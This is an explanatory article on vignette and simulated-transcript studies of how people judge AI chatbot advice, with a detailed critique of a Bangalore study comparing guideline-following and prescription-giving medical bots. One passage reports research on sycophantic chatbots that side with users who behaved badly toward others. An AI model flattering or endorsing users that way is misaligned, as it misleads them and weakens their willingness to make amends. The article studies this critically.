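# Vignette and Simulated-Transcript Studies of How People Judge AI Advice

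## What vignette and transcript studies of AI advice are

In a vignette study of AI advice, people read a short invented situation, usually one where a chatbot has advised somebody, and then answer questions about the advice. They may say whether they would accept it, how much they trust it, or which of two replies they prefer. They don't talk to the chatbot themselves. Often a researcher wrote the reply, or took it from a language model once and showed everybody the same text, so there is no chatbot to talk to. Social scientists used the technique to study welfare, crime and medicine for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

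Interest in vignette and transcript studies of AI advice has grown as more people ask AI for advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, cite consumer surveys and usage data which suggest that up to a fifth of people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, regularly ask them for personal advice. Developers want to know how users will respond to that advice, and showing people a written example is about the cheapest way to find out, though it is harder to establish whether the results are reliable.

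### One question studied three ways

A vignette is a short constructed description of a situation that participants read and respond to. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (Atzmüller and Steiner, 2010) defines it more strictly, requiring the description to represent "a systematic combination of characteristics". *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014), a standard account of the method, adopts this definition. It means that the researcher decides beforehand which details will change between versions, called conditions, and keeps the rest fixed.

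Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people accept a chatbot's advice more readily when it tells a user to stay in a job or to quit. The researcher might write a vignette about Dana, who is 34, works for an insurer, has four months of savings and dreads Mondays. She asks a chatbot whether to resign, and it advises her to stay until she has another offer. A random half of the participants read this version. The other half read the same vignette, except that the chatbot advises her to resign now. All participants then rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to take the advice in Dana's place.

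A simulated transcript is a prepared conversation between a user and a chatbot, shown to participants who took no part in it. In Dana's case, participants would see her messages and the chatbot's replies, perhaps as a picture of a phone screen. The chatbot asks about her savings, she answers, it asks what she dislikes about the work, and it gives its recommendation in the last message. Participants can then react to things the one-paragraph version left out, such as tone, length and whether the chatbot asked sensible questions before giving its opinion. A transcript can also be very short. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people a smartphone screenshot with a single question and a single answer, varying whether the answer was correct and which on-screen cues to its factuality came with it. Participants rated their trust, were told whether the chatbot had been right, and then rated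 their trust again.

In a live study, participants talk with a working AI system. For example, a researcher might recruit people who are actually considering leaving their jobs, have each of them discuss the decision with a chatbot, and ask them later what they did. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar study. They had 2,302 UK residents talk with a chatbot for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships, and asked two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. Of those who had discussed their careers, 64.8% said they had.

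These forms overlap. Many transcript studies open with a vignette that introduces the user, and some live studies have some of the control that a script provides. In *Beyond the Waiting Room*, Li, Gross and colleagues (2024) told 33 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto that they would chat with an automated assistant before seeing the doctor. Sixteen of them chatted with GPT-4, while the other 17 exchanged messages with a medical professional playing the part of the chatbot.

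### Where the method comes from

The oldest source of these studies is American sociology. In *Factorial survey*, Jasso (2020) dates the method's prehistory to comments that Paul Lazarsfeld made on the dissertation of his student Peter Rossi, about showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi later combined this idea with the factorial experiment, which crosses every value of one feature with every value of the others. Five features with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 descriptions, and Aguinis and Bradley report a hiring study whose participants rated that many imaginary applicants.

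The number of possible vignettes grows quickly as features are added. Smith (1986), in *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes*, describes vignettes about welfare that the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, adopted at Rossi's urging. They varied ten features of a young family, including the mother's education and the family's savings and current income, which gave 270,000 possible families. Each respondent judged seven of them. Features that go together in real life, such as schooling and savings, vary almost independently in the vignettes, so an analyst can tell their effects apart.

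Smith's report also gives early evidence that respondents can misunderstand a question even when the situation is carefully worded. Respondents marked what they thought each family's total weekly income ought to be, and 283 of 1,470 at least once marked a figure below what the family already had. Some may have wanted to punish families they considered undeserving, but pretests had suggested that the most common reason was that people marked the size of the benefit they would give instead of the total income.

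Alexander and Becker (1978) argued in *The Use of Vignettes in Survey Research* that asking about concrete descriptions measures opinion more validly and reliably than the abstract questions usual in surveys. Their example concerned the reactions of police and nurses to crime victims. The same argument applies to AI. Someone who is asked in general whether chatbots should give career advice has to imagine a chatbot, a user and a piece of advice, and different people will imagine different ones.

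Other researchers used vignettes more to get people talking than to collect numbers. In a 1987 article, the British sociologist Janet Finch used short stories about family dilemmas to draw out people's beliefs about what relatives owe one another. In this tradition, participants' explanations matter as much as their verdicts. Studies of AI advice that ask participants to justify their choices draw partly on it.

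The practice of asking participants to choose between options comes from conjoint experiments. Participants rank or pick between options that differ in several respects at once, and the researcher infers from their choices how much weight each respect carried. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022), in *Vignette Analysis*, connect the approach with work by Luce and Tukey in 1964 and McFadden in 1974, and note that it became common mainly in marketing. Aguinis and Bradley treat it as one of the two main types of vignette study. In the other, called "paper people", participants read about a person or case and state a judgment. Aguinis and Bradley counted 200 paper-people articles and 128 conjoint articles in 30 management journals from 1994 to 2013, together about 1% of everything those journals published.

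Medical researchers had meanwhile developed a way to do this with conversations. In *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, Cox and Fritz (2022) describe studies in which analogue patients watch or read a consultation while imagining that they are the patient. The researchers script the doctor's part and change one thing in it. In one experiment, the versions differed in how the physician expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis, and participants rated the physician's competence and their own trust. A transcript study of AI advice has nearly the same design, with a chatbot in place of the physician.

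Engineers who build dialogue systems also use saved conversations to compare chatbots, because having people read them is quicker than having people hold new ones. In ACUTE-Eval, a procedure that Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller proposed in 2019, a rater sees two complete conversations side by side and picks the better speaker.

### What prepared material makes possible

The most obvious advantage of vignettes and prepared transcripts is that every participant sees the same words. A live chatbot's answers vary each time and depend on how the user writes, so two people in a live study never judge quite the same advice. For this reason, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed people in Bangalore prepared transcripts instead of a live chatbot.

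Fixed text also lets researchers change one feature while keeping the others the same. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a chatbot sides with a user who has behaved badly towards someone. A chatbot that takes the user's side may also sound warm and human, and either the endorsement or the tone might sway a reader. The researchers therefore varied the two separately in their written experiment. Some replies endorsed the user and others did not, and each group included both human-sounding and machine-sounding replies.

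Vignettes and transcripts also let researchers study responses to advice that is rare or that would be wrong to give. Cox and Fritz call vignettes an ethically acceptable way of studying harmful communication, since no real patient receives it. In the live study by Luettgau and colleagues, software screened every reply and regenerated any that looked harmful before the participant could see it. In a later manual check, 0.09% of the model's messages were judged potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about how people respond to dangerous advice from a live study of that size, run responsibly. In a transcript study, they can show the dangerous reply to every participant and correct it on the next screen.

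Researchers can also use prepared material to study systems that nobody has built. In the same special issue on vignettes, Treischl and Wolbring make this argument for public policy, where a survey can present a hypothetical world without the risk and cost of creating it. A designer unsure whether a chatbot should state its confidence, or refuse certain questions, can mock up both versions in an afternoon. Live studies take longer, and Li and colleagues spent eight weeks at the clinic recruiting their 33 patients, partly because many people in the waiting room felt too ill to take part.

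### Internal and external validity

Most of these advantages serve internal validity, the degree to which the difference in answers came from what the researcher varied and nothing else. Much of this validity comes from random assignment, which makes the groups alike on average before they read anything, but it doesn't remove unintended differences between the texts. If the version that tells Dana to resign is also longer and friendlier than the version that tells her to stay, a difference in acceptance could come from the length or the friendliness. Cox and Fritz add that participants must perceive the change as the researcher meant it. A reply written to sound cautious may strike readers as evasive, so careful researchers ask participants how it came across.

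External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the study. Splitting it into people, situations, materials and outcomes is useful because a study can do well on one and badly on another. Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook on experiments divides it in much the same way, into persons, settings, treatments and outcomes.

Readers who have never wanted to leave a job may judge Dana's chatbot differently from readers who recently drafted a resignation letter. Aguinis and Bradley advise matching the sample to the population of interest and choosing situations participants already know, because answers about unfamiliar ones may be artificial.

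A result about advice on quitting an office job may not hold for advice on stopping a medicine. High-stakes decisions are especially hard to study with vignettes. Aguinis and Bradley doubt that people respond to a hypothetical company merger as they would to a real one, because a written scenario doesn't reproduce the pressure of the decision.

The advice in a vignette or transcript is one sample of what a chatbot might write, and it may be unrepresentative. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked the language model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In the live conversations where it suggested a figure to participants, the average was £36.70. A transcript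 based on the model's direct answer would have shown readers very different advice from what participants received.

*Outcomes.* A study that measures trust has not measured compliance, and neither of these is well-being.

Critics of vignette studies tend to question their external validity. Aguinis and Bradley report the complaint that these studies show only that an effect can happen, not that it does happen outside the experiment. They also quote the psychologist William McGuire, who suspected in 1973 that many experiments test whether the researcher is "a sufficiently ingenious stage manager". The complaint is fair, but how much it matters depends on the question. Showing that an effect can happen is useful to a company that wants to know whether a warning could put readers off bad advice at all, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how many users the warning would protect.

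Cheng and colleagues ran both a vignette study and a live one. In the vignette study, 804 people read a dilemma and a prepared reply. In the live study, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Replies that took the user's side made participants more certain that they, or the character whose part they took, were in the right. The increase was 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the vignette study and about half as large, 1.04 points, in the live one. Because the studies differed in several ways, including whose conflict it was and how long the exchange lasted, the comparison cannot show which difference made the effect smaller.

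### Three claims a study might make

Researchers can draw conclusions of quite different strength from the same set of answers. The most modest conclusion is about how people judge a text, such as that participants who read the cautious reply to Dana rated it higher than other participants rated the bold one. A well-made transcript study supports this conclusion directly, because its participants judged a text.

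A claim about what people would feel as users goes further. An example is the claim that someone in Dana's position would feel reassured by the cautious reply. Participants who only read the conversation had to imagine being in it. They did not choose the questions or wait for the answers, and their own rent was not at stake. Cox and Fritz mention doubts about whether healthy people can adequately imagine living with a chronic illness, and medical researchers have compared analogue patients with real ones to find out how well one group can stand in for the other.

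The most ambitious claim is about what people would do. It is an easy claim to make by mistake, because the usual question, "Would you follow this advice?", sounds like a question about action. The answer is a stated preference, and nothing depends on it. Only a comparison with a record of real decisions, called a behavioural benchmark, can show how closely stated preferences match behaviour. The experiment by Maier and colleagues gives a reason for caution, even though it was live and involved real money. Participants found the AI advisor much more trustworthy than the human one, with a standardised difference of 0.92, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that advice made no difference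 was only weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible, but donations did not differ nearly as much as the trust ratings did.

Studies that use live conversations don't always measure what people do afterwards either. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing participants were to apologise or make amends, but not whether they did. Luettgau and colleagues later asked participants what they had done. Of those who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the comparison group, who had only discussed their hobbies with it.

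## A worked example: choosing between medical chatbots in Bangalore

Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics, antidiarrhoeal drugs and injections that clinical guidelines advise against, and many patients expect them. *Treatment of diarrhea in young children* (Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley, 2013) reports a 2012 survey that asked 404 Indian caregivers which medicine for diarrhoea was strongest. 62% chose antibiotics, and only 23% chose oral rehydration solution, the salt and sugar drink that guidelines recommend. A chatbot that follows the guidelines will therefore sometimes give correct advice that its users don't want. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) wanted to know how people in Bangalore would judge such advice, and whether a short explanation would make it more acceptable.

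### Two bots and three illnesses

The researchers recruited 200 adults by convenience sampling (choosing people who were easy to reach) and ran the study in two phases, with a different 100 people in each. Participants looked at screenshots of WhatsApp conversations about three illnesses, including diarrhoea. One of the vignettes concerned a sick child. For each illness, participants compared two chatbots that gave different advice.

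In phase 1, a bot called Verity followed the clinical guidelines, which could mean recommending rest and no medicine. A bot called Max followed local prescribing habits and offered the antibiotic or injection that a patient might expect from a neighbourhood doctor. In phase 2, a bot called Clarity replaced Verity. Clarity also gave the guideline advice, but added a sentence explaining why the usual treatment was a poor idea in this case. The researchers call this sentence a context-aware nudge. A nudge is a small change in presentation that steers people's choices without removing any option.

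The researchers recorded which bot each participant preferred, why, and whether the participant had prior exposure to the illness. They read the material aloud to some participants. Verity's and Max's conversations were equivalent apart from the treatment. The researchers swapped the two dialogue structures between the bots across versions, so a preference for one way of asking about symptoms would help each bot about equally often.

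Raghunath and colleagues accept that choosing between screenshots is less realistic than talking to a chatbot. They used screenshots so that everyone would judge the same conversations, and because they didn't want a working chatbot recommending unnecessary drugs to people who might be deciding what to do about a similar illness at the time. The second reason is only partly convincing, since those people could still read Max's recommendations in the screenshots. Much of the protection came from the debriefing, when the researchers told participants which treatments matched the guidelines and answered their questions.

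### Counting people and counting choices

Each participant made three choices, one for each illness. Raghunath and colleagues defined a participant's "preferred bot" as the one chosen at least twice. In phase 1, 54 of the 100 people preferred Max, and in phase 2, 85 of the 100 preferred Clarity. They also published the shares who chose the same bot all three times, so readers can work out the rest of the distribution by subtraction.

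| Times the participant chose the guideline bot | Phase 1 (Verity against Max) | Phase 2 (Clarity against Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 11 people | 43 people |
| Two | 35 people | 42 people |
| One | 31 people | 13 people |
| None | 23 people | 2 people |
| People who preferred the guideline bot | 46 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Choices that went to the guideline bot | 134 of 300 (45%) | 226 of 300 (75%) |

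The guideline advice gained 39 percentage points between the phases when counted by people, but 31 when counted by choices. The gains differ because assigning each person to the bot they chose most often exaggerates a clear lead. If someone chooses the guideline bot with probability *p* each time, and the three choices are independent, the probability of choosing it at least twice is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 0.5, the result is also 0.5, but when *p* is 0.75, it is 0.84. So a bot chosen three times in four will be the "preferred bot" of about 84 people in 100, which is very close to the phase 2 result.

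The rule also hides how mixed people's choices were. Of the 54 people who "preferred" Max in phase 1, 31 chose Verity for one of the illnesses. Altogether, 77 of the 100 participants chose the guideline advice at least once, even though it came with no explanation.

This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that a majority of users reject guideline-aligned advice. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least as uneven as 54 to 46 about 48% of the time. The usual 95% margin of error around 54% runs from about 44% to 64%, so the true figure could easily be below half. The individual choices don't provide strong evidence for the claim either. Max won 166 of the 300, an average of 1.66 per person where coin-tossing would give 1.5, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Raghunath and colleagues do say in their results that the majority was statistically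 insignificant, but the abstract doesn't mention this.

"Reject" is also too strong, because participants only picked the better of two options. Someone who picked Max may still have found Verity's advice acceptable. Finding out would have required a separate question about each bot.

Some participants in phase 1 consistently preferred the habitual treatment. If everyone had been choosing at random, about 12 or 13 people would have chosen Max all three times, but 23 did. Choices still split evenly overall because other participants leaned the opposite way.

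### Education

Education was more strongly related to which bot participants preferred than anything else the researchers measured. In phase 1, half of the participants had gone no further than grade twelve, the end of secondary school in India, and the other half had a degree. In the first group, 72% preferred Max, compared with 36% of the graduates, a fairly large standardised difference of 0.78. Each group's preferences also differed significantly from an even split, though the graduates' only just did (*P* = .047). Gender, parenthood and prior exposure to the illness made no significant difference.

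The overall figure of 54% therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers recruited. With the same preferences in each group, Max's share would have been 61% if seven in ten participants had stopped at grade twelve, and 47% if three in ten had. We could not infer from either figure what share of Bangalore prefers Max, because the participants were not a random sample of either educational group. They were also young, with an average age of 30, and about two thirds were men.

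Raghunath and colleagues suggest that the groups had different grounds for thinking advice legitimate. They doubt that less educated people chose worse advice because they knew less medicine. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because education in India goes together with income, work and the kind of doctor people see, and the researchers could not assign it at random as they could the order of a dialogue.

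An education gap remained in phase 2, although both groups moved towards the guideline advice. Its size is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The researchers report a *t* statistic of 5.19 and a standardised difference of 0.74, but with groups of 47 and 53 people, that *t* corresponds to a standardised difference of about 1.04.

### The reasons people gave

Many participants in phase 1 thought a medical consultation should end in treatment. One asked why anybody would take time off work to see a doctor who only told them to go home and rest. Another said of Verity's approach, "Action is better than doing nothing." Participants raised this objection strongly in the case of the sick child, and some saw going without medicine as a risk in itself.

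Others relied on what had seemed to work before. One said that their doctor always gave antibiotics for a fever, so a fever required them. Only two of the 100 participants said that they preferred Verity because antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections. Experience is a poor guide here because most minor infections clear up with or without treatment. *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing* reports two experiments, with 252 and 2,448 British adults, that show how the mistake can sustain itself. Participants imagined having an ear infection, taking antibiotics as a precaution and getting better. They generally credited the antibiotics, even when they had read beforehand that the infection would probably clear up by itself. Those who gave the antibiotics more credit more strongly expected to get them for a later, unrelated illness.

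The third theme was that Max sounded like a doctor. Participants liked his directness and his long medicine names, and one found Verity hard to take seriously because she offered the patient more options than an Indian doctor typically would. Participants also called Max smarter, more human and more empathetic. The researchers had built no such differences into the conversations and had swapped the dialogue structures, so participants probably credited Max with these qualities because they liked the treatment he prescribed.

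That is a reason to be cautious about the rationales in general. A participant who says they chose Max for his empathy may be explaining the choice after the fact. If a developer took the explanation literally and made Verity warmer, people who wanted a prescription might still choose Max.

In phase 2, many participants said they valued Clarity's explanation, but for different reasons. Some followed the argument. One pointed out that an explanation, unlike a bare instruction, can be checked. Others seemed to care more about getting an explanation than about what it said. One took it as a sign that Clarity was educated. The people who still chose Max liked Max's brevity, trusted their own experience with antibiotics, or thought Clarity had overlooked practical pressures such as having to get back to work. One participant argued that a machine would not be wrong, so it didn't need to give reasons.

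### Whether the added sentence made the difference

The change between the phases is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers report a standardised difference of 0.90 based on the preferred bot, and the difference is about 1.07 based on how many times each person chose the guideline bot. It is harder to tell whether the content of Clarity's sentence caused the change.

Raghunath and colleagues don't report assigning people to the phases at random. They tested Verity on one group and Clarity on another, so the groups might have differed from the start. But the groups were similar on everything measured. The average age was 30 in both, 68% of the first group and 72% of the second were men, and the second had three more graduates. At the phase 1 rates, three more graduates would have moved about one person from Max to the guideline bot, but the actual change was 39 people. An unmeasured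 difference would have to be very large to account for the rest.

The interviewers may also have influenced the answers, which is more worrying, and Thies had already helped to measure this effect in Bangalore. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) showed 200 male rickshaw drivers and university students the same music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Of the 200 men, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Among rickshaw drivers interviewed by a foreign researcher with a translator, 35 preferred her phone and 7 preferred the other. In a second experiment, the interviewer's video was visibly blurrier and jerkier than the other. Of the 50 drivers interviewed by the foreign researcher, 27 still preferred it, compared with 4 of 50 when she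 claimed neither video as her own.

Participants in the chatbot study could have tried to please the researchers in the same way if they guessed which bot the researchers favoured. This effect can't have been overwhelming in phase 1, since Verity didn't win. But Clarity was easier to spot as the favourite, because her extra sentence sounded like a public health message. Some of the 39-point gain may have come from this, but we can't tell how much from the published results. Researchers could reduce the problem by having participants answer privately on a tablet, with recorded audio for those who need the text read to them.

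Clarity's replies were also longer than Verity's. People might take a longer reply as a sign of care or expertise, regardless of its content. But one participant praised Max for being "short and crisp", so the extra length put off at least some people. To separate length from content, the researchers could have tested another version of Verity with an equally long sentence that contained no argument, such as a reminder to get plenty of sleep.

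A British experiment suggests that the content of such a sentence can matter a great deal. Theodoropoulou, Lisi and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, had 769 adults read 16 imaginary consultations with a family doctor and say after each one whether they needed antibiotics. The control group read only the symptoms and the result of a chest examination. A second group also read the doctor's opinion of the cause and whether antibiotics would help, in words much like Clarity's. When the symptoms were ambiguous and antibiotics were not needed, 42.7% of the control group thought they needed them, compared with 8.9% of the second group.

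Theodoropoulou and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and had them judge each consultation without a rival doctor to compare. Length can't explain the result either, because the extra text moved people in whichever direction the doctor advised. In ambiguous cases where antibiotics *were* needed, the doctor's opinion raised the share who said yes from 84.8% to 96.9%. The study makes it more plausible that Clarity's sentence had a real effect. But the advice came from a doctor rather than a chatbot, and British participants may be more used to doctors who refuse antibiotics. Some may also have just repeated what the doctor told them.

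The comparison with Max created another difficulty. Clarity's sentence gave a reason against having an injection, which supported her own advice and also counted against Max's, since he recommended one. Max had no sentence in reply, although one would have been easy to write, such as that an injection works faster and gets the patient back to work. The 85% therefore describes how people chose when only Clarity gave a reason. She might have done less well if both bots had given reasons, or if participants had judged her alone.

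The Bangalore study also cannot show whether a confident explanation makes bad advice more attractive, because the explanation always came with the guideline advice. Participants who weighed the argument and participants who simply liked explanations would have made the same choice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), one of whom also worked on the Bangalore study, avoided this problem in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. They showed WhatsApp-style screenshots to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. One bot gave plain information, and the others attributed the same information to local health workers in general, to a particular colleague or to the health department. Half of each bot's answers were correct and half were wrong.

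The workers liked the bot that told stories about colleagues best, choosing it in 53 of 61 comparisons. They also said they would follow its wrong advice 90% of the time on routine questions and 100% on harder ones. The health department bot won only 11 of its 61 comparisons, but the workers said they would follow just 9% of its wrong advice on routine questions and 7% on harder ones. Each percentage is based on only 11 to 20 judgments, but the difference between the bots is too large for the small samples to explain. A study that asked only which bot the workers preferred would have favored the one whose mistakes they were least likely to catch.

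The same test would be easy to add in Bangalore. Some participants would see Max's prescription with a fluent but mistaken justification, and others would see the guideline advice with a sound one. If Max gained as much from his explanation as Clarity did from hers, people would be responding to being given a reason, whether or not it was sound, and a chatbot that gave bad advice fluently could win them over as easily as one that gave good advice.

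Even without that test, Raghunath and colleagues' result is useful. People who compared the screenshots were about evenly divided when the guideline advice came without a reason, and strongly favoured it when it came with one. A fairly small change to the text went with a large change in choices, whether the cause was the argument, the extra length, the lack of a reply from Max or some mixture of these. This is good evidence against a developer's assumption that patients in Bangalore would never accept being told to rest, and a good reason to test an explanation in a working chatbot.

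The participants in Bangalore were asked which of two screenshots they preferred. They had no chatbot to use, so their answers are not evidence about how many people would use the preferred one or take its advice. Yet the abstract of Raghunath's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Please Mind the Sociotechnical Gap*, describes the same line of work as showing that context-aware nudges significantly improve "adoption".

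## Choosing the situations and the participants

Raghunath and colleagues asked 200 people in one city about three illnesses. With other illnesses or other people, the nearly even split in their first phase might have leaned clearly one way. Researchers choose the situations and the participants before they write any dialogue, and careful analysis afterwards can't do much to make up for a bad choice.

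### Picking the situations

Researchers can invent their situations or sample them from a pool, such as questions that users have sent to a chatbot. Inventing them is quicker, but researchers may be tempted to write the cases most likely to show the effect they expect. If they describe a pool and sample from it at random, they can draw conclusions about that pool, and readers can judge how closely it resembles the requests they care about.

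An extreme case is sometimes the right choice. Visser, Bol and colleagues (2018), in *Studying medical communication with video vignettes*, showed participants a surgeon telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis because they needed a strong emotional response to measure. Such a case is a poor choice for studying how people usually react to a chatbot's advice, since most advice is about something milder.

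The stakes also affect how people judge advice. Participants in Bangalore objected strongly to going without medicine when the patient was a child, and a study of adults with colds would not have shown this. Including both low-stakes and high-stakes situations and reporting them separately is safer than publishing one average.

But changing the stakes usually also changes what readers infer about the person asking for advice. Suppose Dana, the insurance worker who asks a chatbot whether to resign, has four months of savings in one version and two weeks' worth in the other. The second Dana has more to lose by resigning, but readers may also decide that she is careless with money or badly paid, and judge the advice differently for that reason.

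### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, worked out when this kind of inference spoils a result. Let *Z* be the version a participant reads, 0 or 1, and let *B* be what the participant believes about the background of the situation, meaning everything the researcher did not intend to vary. The versions are information equivalent if, for every participant *i*,

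*B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0).

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the groups differ only in the belief the researcher meant to vary, because the wording can change other beliefs too. The average difference in their answers is still an effect of the wording, but it combines the effects of every belief the wording changed. It may differ from the effect of the intended belief alone, and can even have the opposite sign.

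Dafoe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked about ten background features, including the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the shortest version of the vignette, the groups' beliefs differed on all ten. Participants who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian ally. A sensible person would draw roughly these inferences from real democracies, so researchers can often predict them by asking what usually goes together with the detail they are varying.

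The same thing can easily happen in a study of AI advice. Suppose two groups read the same transcript, in which a woman asks about a rash and the chatbot advises her to wait another week. One group reads that she used "a free chatbot", the other that she used "a hospital's chatbot". On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to follow the advice averages 4.2 in the first group and 5.0 in the second. The researcher can't attribute the whole difference to deference to hospitals, because the second group also assumes the chatbot is more accurate. When asked how many of its answers in 100 would be correct, the first group guesses 65 and the second 85. If every ten points of assumed accuracy add 0.3 to willingness, accuracy accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8-point difference, leaving 0.2 for everything else about the hospital.

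One remedy is to state the detail that participants would otherwise infer. Both versions could say that doctors checked 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and found 85% correct. Better still, the researcher could vary the figure separately, so that some readers of each version see 85% and others see 65%. The researcher can then use the experiment to estimate how much accuracy matters. Without this step, the 0.3 estimate comes from comparing participants who were optimistic about the chatbot with participants who were not, and the two groups probably differ in other ways.

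When a vignette specifies one detail, readers may still make assumptions about others, such as whether a nurse checks a hospital chatbot's replies or whether a free chatbot sells their data. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's trade and alliances, beliefs about those features became more similar across the groups, but large differences in assumed religion, race and region remained. Specifying a detail can even strengthen another inference. They give the example of setting the scenario in the Middle East, where democracy and religion are more closely related than in the world as a whole. A vignette that specifies everything may also describe something nobody finds believable, such as a famous hospital whose chatbot is right half the time.

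Another remedy is to measure the inferred belief, as the question about correct answers does. This shows how large the problem may be, though it doesn't remove it. A participant who has just accepted the advice may report a high accuracy to justify that decision, so the answers need to be interpreted with some caution.

In a placebo test, participants answer a question about something the varied detail could not have changed. In the rash example, they could be asked how ill the woman was before she opened the chat. The chatbot's owner could not have affected that, so the groups should agree. If readers of the hospital version think she was sicker, they have pictured a different patient, and that may account for part of the 0.8. The questions about the nuclear country likewise concerned its features ten years earlier, before its present government could have affected them. A good placebo question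 is about something that readers are likely to infer and that would affect their main answer. Groups that agree on one placebo question may still differ on others, so it's worth asking several.

Dafoe and colleagues also devised their own remedy, which is to write chance into the story. In their vignette, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either dies and the army takes over, or survives and the country remains a democracy. Beliefs about the background differed much less between these versions than between the others. The rash vignette could include a company that supplies one program to a whole region, and a lottery that decided which towns would get it through their hospital and which as a free app.

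Such stories need careful wording. In another of their experiments, participants read that they had won or lost an employer's lottery for free childcare places. Winners and losers still differed in some of their beliefs about the employer, possibly because the vignette didn't mention the odds. Losers could infer that there were very few places, and winners that there were plenty. Stories built on chance also describe unusual situations, so the results may apply only to similar ones.

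Whether the researcher should hold accuracy constant depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot it already owns wants to know the effect of the name alone, so accuracy should be held constant. Someone predicting which of two existing chatbots people would trust more should let participants make their own inferences about accuracy, because real users will make them too.

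### Sparse and detailed vignettes

Fixing details makes a vignette longer, and longer vignettes tend to produce smaller effects. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated three well-known political experiments, each with more than 4,000 participants, and varied how abstract the material was. In one, participants judged a trade deal that benefited the United States more or less than the other country. Some read a bare description. Others also read either "filler", added only for length, or "charged" detail, which could plausibly affect how people responded to the deal. Charged detail reduced the effect of who gained more, while filler made no significant difference. In an experiment on nuclear weapons, the long vignette also produced a smaller effect than the short one. The added detail didn't reverse the direction of the original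 result in either experiment.

Brutger and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to memory, because participants who read more context were worse at recalling the detail that varied. *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity* (Kreps and Roblin, 2019) suggests a different explanation. In its experiment, 1,400 online participants read the story of the nuclear country as a short vignette, a long vignette or a mock news article. Participants recalled the type of government about equally well in all three formats and found them equally credible, but the short vignette still produced the largest effect. Its readers had made the most assumptions about details the story left out. Those whose short vignette described an autocracy were the least likely to picture its population as mostly white and Christian, which may have made them more willing to attack.

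If readers of a long vignette forget the detail, the smaller effect may be realistic, because users of real chatbots also overlook things. If readers of a short vignette invent the missing facts, part of the larger effect comes from those facts. A researcher can tell which is happening by including a recall question and a few placebo questions.

A short vignette is a reasonable choice for finding out whether an effect exists. A detailed one is better for estimating how much a warning or an explanation would matter among everything else on a user's mind, but it requires more participants. The number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so if added detail halves the effect, the study needs four times as many people.

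### Invented problems and the participant's own

Some researchers worry that participants won't take a made-up situation seriously. Brutger and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the scenario was hypothetical. In two experiments the other participants got no such reminder, and in the third, on immigration policy, some were told that the scenario was real. None of this noticeably changed the results, so researchers can be honest that a vignette is invented without expecting much harm to the study.

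Even an immigration policy described as real is not the participant's own problem. Asking people to recall a decision they face or a quarrel they had brings in real stakes and details that no researcher could write. Participants also know what they left out, so they can recognise advice that ignores their circumstances. However, each participant then judges a different situation, so answers vary more and one prepared transcript can't fit every problem. Random assignment still makes the recalled problems similar on average across conditions. People also choose what to recall, and may avoid anything embarrassing.

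Cheng and colleagues' two studies differed both in format and in whose problem the advice addressed, so a cleaner comparison would use the same format throughout. All participants could describe a problem of their own, and a random half would then judge advice about it while the other half judged advice about someone else's problem.

When the problem is invented, researchers often write an introduction to help participants imagine themselves in the role. The evidence on how to do this is thin. Visser and colleagues had 181 students imagine being the cancer patient. Half saw a film of the patient in a waiting area while a voice read the introduction, and half read the same words on a screen for the same 49 seconds. The film raised blood pressure more, but the difference was barely significant (*P* = .048 during the introduction). It made no difference to how far students identified with the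 patient, paid attention or felt absorbed in the story. Students reported less emotional involvement when they saw the filmed introduction and the camera stayed on the surgeon throughout the video that followed.

All the students got some kind of introduction, so the experiment can't show whether an introduction is better than none. It gives little reason to film one for a study of written chatbot advice. A short written introduction that gives the necessary facts, in the same words for every condition, is probably enough.

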